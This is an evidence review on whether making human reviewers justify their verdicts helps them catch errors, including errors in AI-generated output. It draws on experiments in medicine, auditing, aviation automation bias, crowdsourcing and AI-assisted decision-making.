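Some medical experiments help separate what people write from where they look. In one that Mamede and Schmidt describe, Sibbald and colleagues had residents examine a simulator of the heart and lungs, give a diagnosis, and then check it against a list of the main parts of a heart examination. The list helped when the residents could examine the simulator again, but not when they had to rely on what they remembered.

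In another experiment with ECGs, doctors improved their diagnoses when they verified them with a checklist of features to inspect, but not when they verified them without guidance. Shimizu and colleagues compared two kinds of checklist among medical students. One focused their attention on the case and improved their diagnoses of complex patients. The other contained questions about their thinking, such as whether some bias had affected their judgement, and had no benefit.

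In all three experiments, people did better when they were directed back to particular evidence. None of the checklists required them to write an argument, so writing may not be necessary for much of the benefit of deliberate reflection. An organisation that wants reviewers to catch a wrong figure in an abstract might do better to require them to open the results table than to ask for a paragraph on why the abstract is sound.

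It is easy to write "normal" under a heading after a glance, so a form can list the right place to look without getting anyone to examine it properly. *Structured Reporting in Neuroradiology* describes how an expert reading brain scans missed a benign tumour on a nerve, a bulge in an artery and a small stroke, even though the form had items on tumours, blood vessels and the signal that reveals a stroke. Gormly, Brown and Agarwal (2024), in *Errors in oncology CT*, examined 134 cancer scan reports containing known mistakes. In 96% of them the radiologist had failed to detect something, and 68% of the missed lesions were in places where that cancer typically spreads. Radiologists had used a template for 92 of the 134 reports.

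Writing could still help by making people check more carefully. A reviewer who must copy out the figure from the results table has to find it first, and a doctor who must list the findings against pneumonia has to go back through the patient's notes. Mamede and Schmidt similarly consider whether detailed instructions work partly because people skip fewer checks. To test whether the searching helps or the writing itself does, researchers could give two groups the same amount of time. One group would write the three lists, and the other would search for the same three kinds of evidence and point to each item without writing anything.

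## Does having to justify a verdict make reviewers more accurate?

When an organisation requires reviewers to give reasons, it usually wants someone else to read them, such as a manager or an auditor. Expecting a reader can make people more careful, and in one simulated flying task, people who expected to justify themselves made fewer errors with an automated aid. But it can also lead people to write what the reader wants to hear, or to defend a verdict they have already given. The effect depends largely on when they have to give their reasons and what they know about the reader.

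### Writing for someone else

Someone who explains a page to themselves succeeds by understanding it, but someone who justifies a verdict succeeds if the reader accepts it, even if the verdict is wrong. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, predicted that people would choose between three strategies. People who knew what the audience thought would agree with it, because that takes the least effort. Those who didn't know would try to anticipate objections, and those who had already committed to a position would look for reasons why they were right.

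A reviewer who knows that the manager wants the meiosis page published today can simply approve it. A reviewer who doesn't know what the manager thinks might wonder if she will ask whether they checked the order of the stages. A reviewer who approved the page yesterday, if asked to justify that verdict now, will probably write that the page is clear and well organised.

Tetlock and colleagues tested their predictions on 325 people, who gave their views on four political issues, including capital punishment. Some believed their answers were confidential, while others expected to justify them to another participant. Everyone spent five minutes per issue writing down their thoughts, either before or after stating a position. Coders scored these thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A 1 meant the writer saw only one side, and a 3 meant the writer recognised at least two.

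| Whom people expected to justify their views to | Complexity, thoughts written before taking a position | Complexity, thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they didn't know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting to justify themselves to a stranger made people think in more complex ways if they wrote before taking a position, and in simpler ways if they took a position first. People who wrote first and knew whether their audience was liberal or conservative shifted towards its views. On a seven-point scale of liberalism, they averaged 5.49 for a liberal audience and 4.37 for a conservative one, compared with 4.80 when nobody would question them. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock compares some shifts of this kind to an elastic band, because people return to their earlier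 views once the audience has gone.

All the accountable participants knew before they took a position that they would have to justify it. So announcing the requirement early isn't enough if reviewers still have to enter the verdict on the form before their reasons. However, the experiment measured complexity, not accuracy, since views on capital punishment can't be scored as right or wrong. Even the highest-scoring group averaged only 2.05, about halfway between seeing one side and recognising two.

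### The conditions under which it helps

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research and concluded that accountability can reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy, knows something about the subject, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is more interested in how people reached their judgement than in a particular outcome.

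Real reviewers can rarely meet all of these conditions. Wilkins (2019) points out in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* that people usually know their audience. A manager can avoid revealing a preference before the reviewer decides, but will have trouble hiding that rejecting an output delays a launch. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising professionals in a simulated meeting, found that accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information their colleagues would find acceptable over the most accurate information.

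Judging people on how they decide is called process accountability, and judging them on whether they are right is called outcome accountability. Laboratory studies mostly find that process accountability works better. But Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, note that participants in most of these studies didn't know which procedures their evaluators considered good, so they had to think of something they could defend to anyone. Employees generally do know, and can follow the approved procedure without thinking much. The experimenters may also have treated the process group with more respect, by offering them an interview about their reasoning while the outcome group got only a bonus for correct answers. Patil and colleagues suggest that even the difference between "we ask that you explain" and "you will be required to explain" could matter.

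They also describe an exception from de Langhe and colleagues (2011), who found that outcome accountability improved performance on tasks that called for holistic judgement. A reviewer who senses that a condolence letter sounds wrong might likewise do better if the organisation scores the verdict without asking for the reasoning.

Accountability can make people try harder, but it can't supply knowledge they lack. Kennedy (1993) found that business students gave too much weight to whatever evidence they read last, and that this bias disappeared when they expected to justify their judgements, because more effort was enough to correct it. In a later study (1995), she told people how a company had fared and asked them to ignore this when estimating what others would have predicted. Accountability didn't help, because people couldn't ignore the outcome however hard they tried.

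Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, use signal detection theory to make a similar point about intelligence analysts. Unless accountability changes what information people use or how they use it, it can only shift their criterion, meaning how readily they raise an alarm. If managers complain about missed flaws but never about false alarms, reviewers will flag more outputs even if they are no better at recognising bad ones.

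### Accountability and automated aids

The best-known test of accountability with automation used a simulated flight. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a version of the task without accountability. Students used a joystick to keep a target centred while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their plane passed a marked point. Half of the 80 students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The students with the aid knew that it made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

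The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the gauges or the map contradicted them. They still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events, compared with about 84 for students without the aid.

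Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then used this kind of task to test accountability. They told different groups of students that they would have to explain and justify either their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their response times or their tracking with the joystick afterwards. Another group wasn't accountable for anything. Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer unannounced events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Accountability for speed or tracking had no such benefit. An organisation that wants reviewers to catch errors should therefore hold them accountable for their accuracy rather than for how many outputs they clear in an hour.

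A student who ignored the aid would never follow a wrong instruction, so that improvement could reflect distrust. But students also missed fewer events that the aid didn't announce, which required watching the gauges more closely. Wilkins also says the experiment showed better performance as well as fewer errors, which would be surprising if students had simply ignored an aid that was usually right. The result is encouraging, but students could check the aid by glancing at an instrument that never failed, and someone reviewing a page on meiosis has no such instrument.

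By contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights, although pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also report less bias among people who saw themselves as accountable. These correlations may just mean that conscientious people feel accountable and also check their instruments. Professionals may already feel so responsible that an experimenter can do little to increase that feeling.

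Reminding people of their responsibility doesn't seem to be enough either. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which stressing that users were responsible for the final decision didn't help. But *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, distinguishes responsibility, a duty to complete a task, from accountability, an obligation to explain and justify the decision. People can therefore accept responsibility without preparing an explanation.

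Raising the stakes may even backfire. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) had 302 people decide whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was wrong half the time. Everyone earned $0.50 per correct answer, and in one condition they also lost $0.80 per wrong one. When people could lose money, they were slightly less likely to stick to a correct judgement that the AI contradicted, by about 6% when the AI gave no explanation and 8% when it gave a written one. These differences weren't statistically reliable, but they don't suggest a benefit. People get only about 55% of these reviews right, so extra effort was unlikely to help much. Nobody had to give reasons, so the experiment tests pressure rather than justification.

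Having to justify a decision may also make people rely more on AI advice. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) asked people to estimate the value of a house, showed them an estimate by an algorithm or an estate agent, and let them revise their own. Some were deciding whether to sell the house, and others were reporting its value on a loan application, where they could expect more scrutiny. When people had no information about the algorithm's accuracy, those reporting the value relied on it more than those deciding whether to sell. Aghazadeh and colleagues think this is because algorithms seem objective. However, the two situations differ in more than scrutiny, and the study measured reliance, not accuracy. Still, a reviewer who worries about criticism may find it easier and safer to write "the system recommended it"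 than to record a personal doubt.

### Annotators who must show their evidence

McDonnell and colleagues (2016) had crowd workers judge how relevant web pages were to a search query. Some also had to copy out two or three sentences from the page that supported their rating. Across more than 10,000 judgements, those with an excerpt were more reliable. Finding the excerpt slowed workers down at first, but took almost no extra time with some practice.

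This is among the most favourable evidence for requiring reasons, partly because extra time can't easily explain the gain. But workers only had to find a passage, not write an argument, and finding a passage is difficult without reading the page. The requirement may also have put off workers who hoped to click through the task, which would raise average accuracy without improving anyone's judgement.

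In a follow-up, Kutlu and colleagues (2018) collected about 25,000 judgements with excerpts to investigate why crowd workers and expert assessors disagreed. Many of the workers' ratings turned out to be defensible, and in many cases the expert was wrong. Without the excerpts, the researchers would probably have counted these ratings as crowd errors. The excerpts therefore helped the researchers evaluate the judgements, whether or not supplying them made the workers more accurate.

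Drapeau and colleagues (2016) asked some workers to justify their answers to a hard language task, then showed these arguments to workers who had answered differently. The accuracy of individual workers rose by 20%. Because people read objections and reconsidered their answers, this gain doesn't show that writing a justification helps the writer. Nangia and colleagues (2021) studied a related task, in which crowd workers wrote test questions for language models. Requiring the workers to explain their questions didn't by itself lead to harder ones, whereas training and expert feedback did help.

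A reviewer can easily justify rejecting AI output by quoting the faulty sentence. Approval is harder to justify with a quote, because no sentence on the meiosis page shows that all the others are correct. The closest equivalent would be to have the reviewer quote a textbook line that confirms each important claim. A reviewer who looked up when cells copy their DNA would then find the error.

### What auditors put in the file

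Auditors are a natural comparison for overseers because they have to document their judgements for colleagues who review the work. Aghazadeh and colleagues cite a study by Koonce, Anderson and Marchant (1995) in which auditors who expected a review wrote more thorough justifications than those who didn't, but a thorough justification can still support a wrong conclusion.

Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003) studied whether the format of the justification matters. Auditors assessed a client's control environment, the attitudes and arrangements at a company that make fraud and error less likely. Each then wrote one of three types of memo. A supporting memo contained only evidence for their conclusion, a balanced memo contained evidence on both sides, and a component memo dealt with each part of the control environment separately. The format affected the assessments of both the auditors who wrote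 the memos and the auditors who reviewed them.

A written justification can mislead the next reviewer. Organisations add a second reviewer to catch the first one's mistakes, but the second often works from what the first wrote down. Suppose the first reviewer of an AI-written research summary records five reasons to trust it and leaves out a figure that didn't match. The second reviewer can assess all five reasons correctly and still approve the summary. Asking the first reviewer for evidence for and against trusting the summary makes such an omission less likely, although a reviewer who has already decided can satisfy the request with trivial objections.

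### Reasons for and reasons against

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) compared how reasons for and against an answer affect people's confidence in it. Participants answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and estimated the probability that they were right, a task in which people are usually overconfident. In the first experiment, some participants listed reasons for and against both answers before choosing, and their confidence then matched their accuracy better. In the second, participants chose an answer and then wrote a reason supporting it, a reason contradicting it, or one of each. Confidence matched accuracy better only among those who wrote just a contradicting reason.

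Giving supporting reasons probably made no difference because people had already thought of some. Koriat and colleagues argued that people search mainly for evidence for the answer they have chosen, and base their confidence on how much they find. If so, reviewers who fill in a comment box labelled "Why is this output acceptable?" are writing down the kind of reasons they would have looked for anyway.

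Later results are mixed. Fischhoff and MacGregor (1982) found little benefit from listing reasons when people made forecasts. Hoch (1985) had business students predict how their job searches would go. Thinking of reasons why things might go badly made their predictions more accurate, while thinking of reasons for success had no effect. Thinking of negative reasons helped mainly with fairly unlikely outcomes, where the students had been too optimistic. The dermatology students who listed features for and against their diagnoses stayed as overconfident as the students who did puzzles.

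Reviewers can become better calibrated without getting better at detecting errors. Someone who is right 70% of the time but always claims to be 80% sure could become perfectly calibrated by subtracting ten points from every estimate, and would still be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Reasons against a verdict help a reviewer find errors only if they lower confidence more in wrong verdicts than in right ones. A trial could test this by comparing how much confidence drops in right and wrong verdicts.

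It also matters which side reviewers have to argue. Always asking them what might be wrong with the output encourages suspicion, which will probably increase false alarms as well as the number of errors caught. Asking for the best reason against their verdict, whatever it is, means that a reviewer who wants to reject a sound page also has to consider that it may be right.

Asking reviewers for one reason a verdict might be wrong is probably enough. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) told people how a historical conflict had ended and asked them to list ways it could have ended differently. Those asked for ten considered the actual outcome more inevitable than those asked for two, apparently because they took the difficulty of thinking of alternatives as a sign that there weren't any. A reviewer asked for ten objections to a verdict may run out after three and conclude that the verdict must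 be right.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

The main objection to requiring reasons is that people may not know why they judged as they did. In a study that Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. They said they had chosen on quality, and when asked whether position could have played a part, nearly all of them denied it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe what caused a judgement, so they give a plausible cause instead.

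Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps, a failure the researchers called choice blindness. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Hall and colleagues (2012) later secretly reversed some of people's answers to a survey on moral issues, and many people argued for the opposite of what they had first said.

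A reviewer's stated reasons can also make a decision look more careful than it was. According to *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2019), people may overestimate how much evidence they weigh before reaching a conclusion. For example, a reviewer could decide after the first paragraph of a five-paragraph text and still sincerely cite evidence from all five as the basis for the verdict.

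Defenders of verbal reports reply that these experiments asked people why they had done something, and Ericsson and Simon's theory already predicts that such reports will often be unreliable. Newell and Shanks (2014) argue that the shoppers may not have been wrong. If people examine the stockings from left to right and compare each pair with the one before, the last pair may seem slightly better to them. Position then affects the comparison, but they still choose by perceived quality. Defenders also argue that people who choose between similar faces, with nothing at stake, have little reason to remember why. A reviewer who rejects a page because of a sentence about prophase, however, can point to the sentence.

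These replies show that people don't always invent their reasons, but not that anyone can tell from a written justification whether its author invented it. An organisation therefore shouldn't treat a reviewer's comments as proof of what the reviewer checked. A log of which sources the reviewer opened, and for how long, would be better evidence.

The objection is much weaker against the idea that giving reasons improves accuracy, because a reason can help even if it didn't cause the verdict. In the experiment by Koriat and colleagues, writing a reason against an answer improved calibration, though that reason couldn't have caused the answer. A reason can also be worth checking whatever its origin. If a reviewer rejects a summary on a hunch and then invents the explanation that a figure looks too high, anyone can compare the figure with the results table.

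But people are poor judges of reasons they have just invented. Trouche and colleagues (2016) had people solve reasoning problems and write arguments for their answers. They later asked each participant to evaluate an argument that seemed to be someone else's but was sometimes the participant's own. About half of the participants didn't recognise their own argument, and more than half of these rejected it. They were more likely to reject it if their original answer had been wrong. People could evidently see the argument's weakness once they no longer felt they had to defend it. A written justification may therefore help catch more errors if someone other than its author reads it critically before the verdict takes effect.

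## Do people reject more AI errors when they must justify accepting AI output?

In the most direct test so far, students who had to write a reason for each decision about an AI system's suggestions accepted far fewer flawed suggestions than students who did not, and about as many sound ones. However, each student made only eight decisions, those who wrote reasons took more than twice as long, and many of the reasons were poor. Most other attempts to make people think harder about AI output change how often they follow it, without making them much better at telling when it is wrong.

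### The written-justification trial

Tao and colleagues published a trial in September 2026 that they ran in a data science course at a US university. Students spent up to 20 minutes writing a short proposal for using data to settle a debate about teaching. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, then produced eight suggestions for improving each proposal, four sound and four deliberately flawed. Students saw all eight at once, with a note that AI content can include mistakes, and decided which ones the model should carry out. One group of 65 students only accepted or rejected each suggestion. Another 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

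Every student faced the same four kinds of flaw. One suggestion offered a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Another recommended an irrelevant data source, and a third drew a conclusion the results wouldn't support. The fourth recommended placing the main hypothesis after a long background section, which doesn't suit a short proposal. Tao and colleagues checked 152 of the suggestions and found that 147 were sound or flawed as intended.

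| | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Catch rate | 35% | 59% |
| False alarm rate | 19% | 14% |
| d′ | 0.49 | 1.31 |
| c | 0.63 | 0.43 |

The d′ and c values are rough because they are calculated from pooled rates, which treats each group as one person making about 500 decisions. Even so, the difference in d′ is large. A lower criterion alone can't explain it, because the students who wrote reasons also rejected slightly fewer sound suggestions, though that difference could easily be chance. If both groups had the same false alarm rate of 19%, d′ would still have risen to about 1.1. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between students, the requirement also reduced acceptance of flawed suggestions much more than acceptance of sound ones (p < 0.001).

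Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than students would normally see. If only one in ten had been flawed and each group's catch and false alarm rates had stayed the same, most rejections in both groups would have been mistakes. Only 17% would have been correct in the group that didn't give reasons, compared with 32% in the group that did.

The students had to give reasons for both accepting and rejecting AI output. An organisation that required reasons only for accepting it would probably get more false alarms than this trial did.

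### Was it the reasons that helped?

Tao and colleagues conclude that putting reasoning into words helped, rather than just having more to click. The trial does rule out item-by-item decisions as the explanation, because both groups decided on each suggestion separately. Separate decisions didn't seem to reduce wholesale acceptance either. Among students who had to decide one by one without giving reasons, 31% accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32% in a third group that could accept everything with a single choice. Among students who had to give reasons, 15.6% accepted all eight, although the difference from 31% wasn't quite significant (p = 0.07).

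Accountability is also an unlikely explanation, since the students were anonymous and nobody graded the exercise. Suspicion is harder to rule out, because students who took the request for reasons as a warning might have read more carefully instead of rejecting more freely. That would raise d′ even if writing the reasons didn't help.

The biggest gap in the argument is that the time students spent, rather than the justifying itself, could explain the result. Among students who didn't accept everything, those who wrote reasons spent a median of 297 seconds on their decisions, compared with 121 for those who didn't write reasons. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of justifying from the effect of the time it takes. Extra time clearly wasn't enough for everyone, since the ten students who wrote reasons and still accepted everything caught nothing, despite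 taking a median of 123 seconds, about as long as the more selective students in the other group. But they must have spent part of that time typing, and they may have been people who would never have looked closely.

Requiring reasons seems to have helped students who were already making some effort, as well as those who would otherwise have clicked "accept" eight times. Excluding everyone who accepted all eight, the catch rate was about 51% without reasons and 70% with them, and the false alarm rate was about 27% without reasons and 17% with them, corresponding to a d′ of roughly 0.6 and 1.5. This comparison is no longer properly randomised, because the requirement affected who was left out.

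### What the students wrote

The students' written justifications often showed no reasoning, although one would expect them to if putting reasoning into words is what helped. The most common reason for accepting any of the flawed suggestions was a vague endorsement such as "stronger evidence" or "worth adding". Other students applied a rule of thumb ("extra evidence always nice") or repeated the benefit stated in the suggestion, that it would improve the flow of the text.

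Students who rejected a flawed suggestion often missed the flaw itself. This table shows how many of the 64 students gave a reason that identified it.

| Flaw | Students who named it, of 64 |
|---|---|
| Made-up or misapplied theory | 14 |
| Irrelevant source of data | 20 |
| Conclusion that the results wouldn't support | 22 |
| Structure that doesn't suit a proposal | 9 cited the conventions of the genre, 8 the requirements of the task |

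Students named the flaw in only about half of their roughly 150 rejections of flawed suggestions, even assuming that no student gave both of the reasons in the last row. In the other rejections, they did not give what Chen and colleagues call a right reason.

The false theory is the most worrying case. The groups clearly differed in how often they accepted it (p = 0.002), yet few students noticed that the theory or its references were false. More of them (24) objected that it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. One asked why they would propose evidence against their own side. But good academic writing deals with opposing evidence, so a student who rejects suggestions on these grounds will sometimes reject good advice. The trial would not have shown this, because the sound suggestion about theory always supported the student's hypothesis,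 so students who rejected whatever disagreed with them could have scored well on both theory suggestions.

Students could name invalid reasoning more easily than a false theory. Most of those who rejected the unsupported conclusion pointed out the faulty logic, which they could find by reading the suggestion carefully. Students had to know the field or look up the source to expose the false theory. A few looked it up, and one noted that the journal's name sounded invented. Tao and colleagues worry that the requirement will mostly help students who already know enough to catch the errors. They couldn't test this because they hadn't measured the anonymous students' prior knowledge.

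Some students wrote "Not really necessary" for all four flawed suggestions. They were right to reject every one, and they may have judged each carefully without bothering to write down their reasons. But a manager can't tell from a comment like this whether the reviewer checked the suggestion carefully.

### Making people stop without making them write

Researchers use cognitive forcing functions to make people think harder. Written justification is one of these, but many others involve no writing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) popularised the idea with an experiment in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI system suggested a replacement, but in a quarter of the pictures it had overlooked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates.

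Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, which required them to click to see the suggestion, answer first and then revise, or wait 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.

| | No AI | AI suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient chosen, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient chosen when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
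| AI's wrong ingredient chosen | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped people resist the AI when it was wrong, but people using them still did much worse on those pictures than people with no AI. Overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Judging from the averages, people with a forcing design chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with about 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so these losses nearly cancelled out the gains on the pictures it got wrong.

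Later work sometimes describes this experiment as closer to a test of articulation than it was. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) says it required people to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but none of the three designs included that requirement. Buçinca and colleagues also found no significant differences between the three designs, so making people wait may help about as much as making them commit to an answer, although the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

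People found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones. Those who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Organisations that choose review tools by asking reviewers what they like may therefore end up with tools that leave more errors undetected.

Buçinca and colleagues report that the designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. When the AI was wrong, accuracy on the complete answer, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement, rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such thinking and from 3% to 6% among the others. But the two groups gained about equally in finding the right ingredient.

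Forcing interventions haven't always worked. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three of them failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some forcing functions have made people more inclined to defer to automation. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities in pictures. A disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally didn't help people distinguish good advice from bad.

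More informative displays can also fail to help people catch AI errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people overruled an AI adviser in 30.5% of trials. The advice they rejected was correct more than two-thirds of the time. Changing how the advice was presented, for instance by adding plain-language explanations, affected how often people followed correct advice but had no detectable effect on how often they corrected the AI's mistakes.

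### Asking for advice, or deciding first

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these ideas more thoroughly, in three experiments where people judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI system was right 92.5% of the time. In the first experiment, 80 people sometimes saw its verdict automatically and sometimes only if they pressed a key. When they had the choice, they asked for the verdict on 27% of pairs. Having the choice made them slightly less accurate when the AI was right (p = 0.049), because they often missed good advice, and did not make them reliably more accurate when it was wrong. In the second experiment, people always saw the verdict but could choose whether to see a similarity score as well, and again their overall accuracy didn't improve.

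People may rely heavily on advice even when they can choose whether to see it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people could decline to answer questions. Once they had access to an AI adviser that was usually wrong, they almost stopped declining, even when they had to ask for its advice. Without money at stake, they answered more questions than people with no AI but were right only about a third as often.

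In the third face-matching experiment, 86 people decided first and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted theirs. They could then change their minds, and did so 44% of the time. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance, though people also reject more correct advice. This conclusion covers only the cases where advice appeared. For oversight, a more useful measure counts every final decision that matched a wrong verdict, including those where the person had made the same mistake and so never saw the advice. The following figures come from the decision shares they report.

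| | Verdict shown with the photographs | Decide first, verdict shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI verdicts rejected | 72% | 62% |
| Correct AI verdicts rejected | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| All decisions correct | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| d′ | 2.13 | 2.03 |

On this count, deciding first led people to reject fewer of the AI's correct verdicts and fewer of its wrong ones, and their ability to tell the two apart hardly changed. The main problem was that people and the AI sometimes made the same mistake, and without a disagreement, nothing prompted the person to look again. An organisation that asks reviewers for reasons only when they disagree with a model would also fail to prompt a second look at these shared mistakes, which need it most.

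### Which question to ask

The wording of a question put to reviewers may matter as much as whether they are asked one. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review a language model's plans for writing tasks and the resulting drafts. Three of the five plans contained a planted flaw: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant ones. Before giving their final assessment, one group had to say what the model must have assumed in choosing a particular step, by picking from a list or writing their own answer. A second group had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group answered neither.

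People who considered assumptions judged the plans most accurately, and people who considered "what if" questions judged them least accurately. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. People still rated the "what if" question as more helpful. Everyone, including the control group, had to write feedback on each output, so the experiment measures the effect of adding a question to a written review, not the effect of writing itself.

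A second analysis in the same paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, found the opposite. The assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of an accurate judgement (p = 0.002). But this analysis also ranks all four groups in exactly the reverse order of the raw results, and it shows flawed plans as easier to judge than sound ones, while the raw results show them as harder. The most likely explanation is that it counted wrong judgements as right ones. If so, it supports asking about assumptions. Until someone checks the data, the safest conclusion is that asking about assumptions beat asking "what if".

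That would make sense for reviewers. They have to look at a step to say what it assumes, but they can speculate about the consequences of its failure without checking whether the step is right.

### Better decisions without better reasons

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on how online platforms deal with illegal content, people who report a post as illegal must explain why, which is something like an articulation requirement. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) built a mock social media site and asked 450 people to report posts that broke German criminal law. For each post, participants chose the legal provision it violated and wrote an explanation.

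A third of them had no AI help, a third saw a single recommended provision with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. Everyone with AI help handled one post on which the AI was right and one on which it was wrong. Even in the version with arguments on both sides, the AI's wrong answer had the stronger support.

| | Single recommendation | Arguments for and against |
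|---|---|---|
| Right provision chosen when the AI was wrong | 46% | 74% |
| Right provision chosen when the AI was right | 87% | 82% |
| Median time per decision when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

Seeing both sides made people much more likely to choose correctly when the AI was wrong. Their accuracy fell slightly when the AI was right, and although that drop wasn't statistically significant, Sekwenz and colleagues couldn't rule out a real one. They also excluded people who had reported harmless posts, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people would mistake legal posts for illegal ones.

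Better decisions didn't come with better explanations. Two trained raters scored the explanations on coverage of the elements of the offence, depth of reasoning, consideration of proportionality, and overall quality. The three groups didn't differ reliably on any of these. People made many more mistakes on the posts where the AI was wrong, but their explanations for those posts weren't noticeably worse. A supervisor would have had trouble identifying the wrong decisions from the quality of the explanations.

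More than half of the people who saw a single wrong recommendation chose wrongly, even though they knew they would have to explain their choice. Requiring an explanation therefore didn't reliably lead people to the alternatives. It may have led some of them there, but the experiment can't show this because it had no group that chose a provision without explaining.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

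An overseer who notices an error must also act on it. In a study by Dong and colleagues, experts scored teaching videos and then saw an AI judge's scores. They rated their agreement with each AI score from 1 to 5 and could then change their own. The researchers planted 26 errors, each a score at least two points away from the AI's real one.

The experts' agreement averaged 2.73 for the planted scores and 3.85 for correct ones. They flagged larger errors more often, catching 29% of planted scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They also flagged more of the scores that were too generous (51%) than too harsh (40%). But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases after seeing a planted score, and 17% after seeing a correct one.

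Dong and colleagues take this to mean that experts often recognise a problem without changing their ratings. That is true, but it isn't necessarily a failure. Someone who has already given a video a reasonable score and then sees a bad one from an AI system should usually leave their own score alone. The low revision rate for correct AI scores is more of a concern, because the experts' own ratings were often off. On scores the researchers hadn't altered, the experts' average error fell only from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment. (Some of that improvement could have come from rating the videos a second time.)

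Reviewers leave many of the errors they notice uncorrected, so an organisation would need to record both their doubts and their changes to know what they noticed and whether anyone fixed it. Tao and colleagues avoided part of this problem because rejecting a suggestion kept it out of the revised proposal, but they didn't assess whether the revised proposals were any better.

### Time, fatigue and boilerplate

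Writing reasons added about 22 seconds per suggestion, judging by the medians for students who didn't accept everything. Suppose a reviewer checks 200 outputs a day, 20 of them flawed, and performs as the students did. Writing reasons would take about 73 extra minutes a day, and the reviewer would catch about 12 flaws instead of seven and raise about 25 false alarms instead of 34. The extra time would be worthwhile for medical advice but probably not for captions on holiday photos.

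It is much less certain that reviewers would keep performing that way. The students wrote eight reasons once, as part of a class, and some were already copying and pasting. A reviewer who writes two hundred a day has far more cause to do so. *Who Does What?* mentions alert fatigue among physicians, who can get so used to warnings that they stop paying attention to them. Reviewers could also stop paying attention to a comment box that appears with every output.

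It isn't clear that longer comments would help. Tao and colleagues mention that some university teachers in Australia have students keep a "decision log", in which they justify each piece of AI output in 50 to 75 words. For the eight suggestions in the trial, students would have had to write 400 to 600 words about proposals that averaged 359 words. Students facing that much extra writing might well ask a language model to do it.

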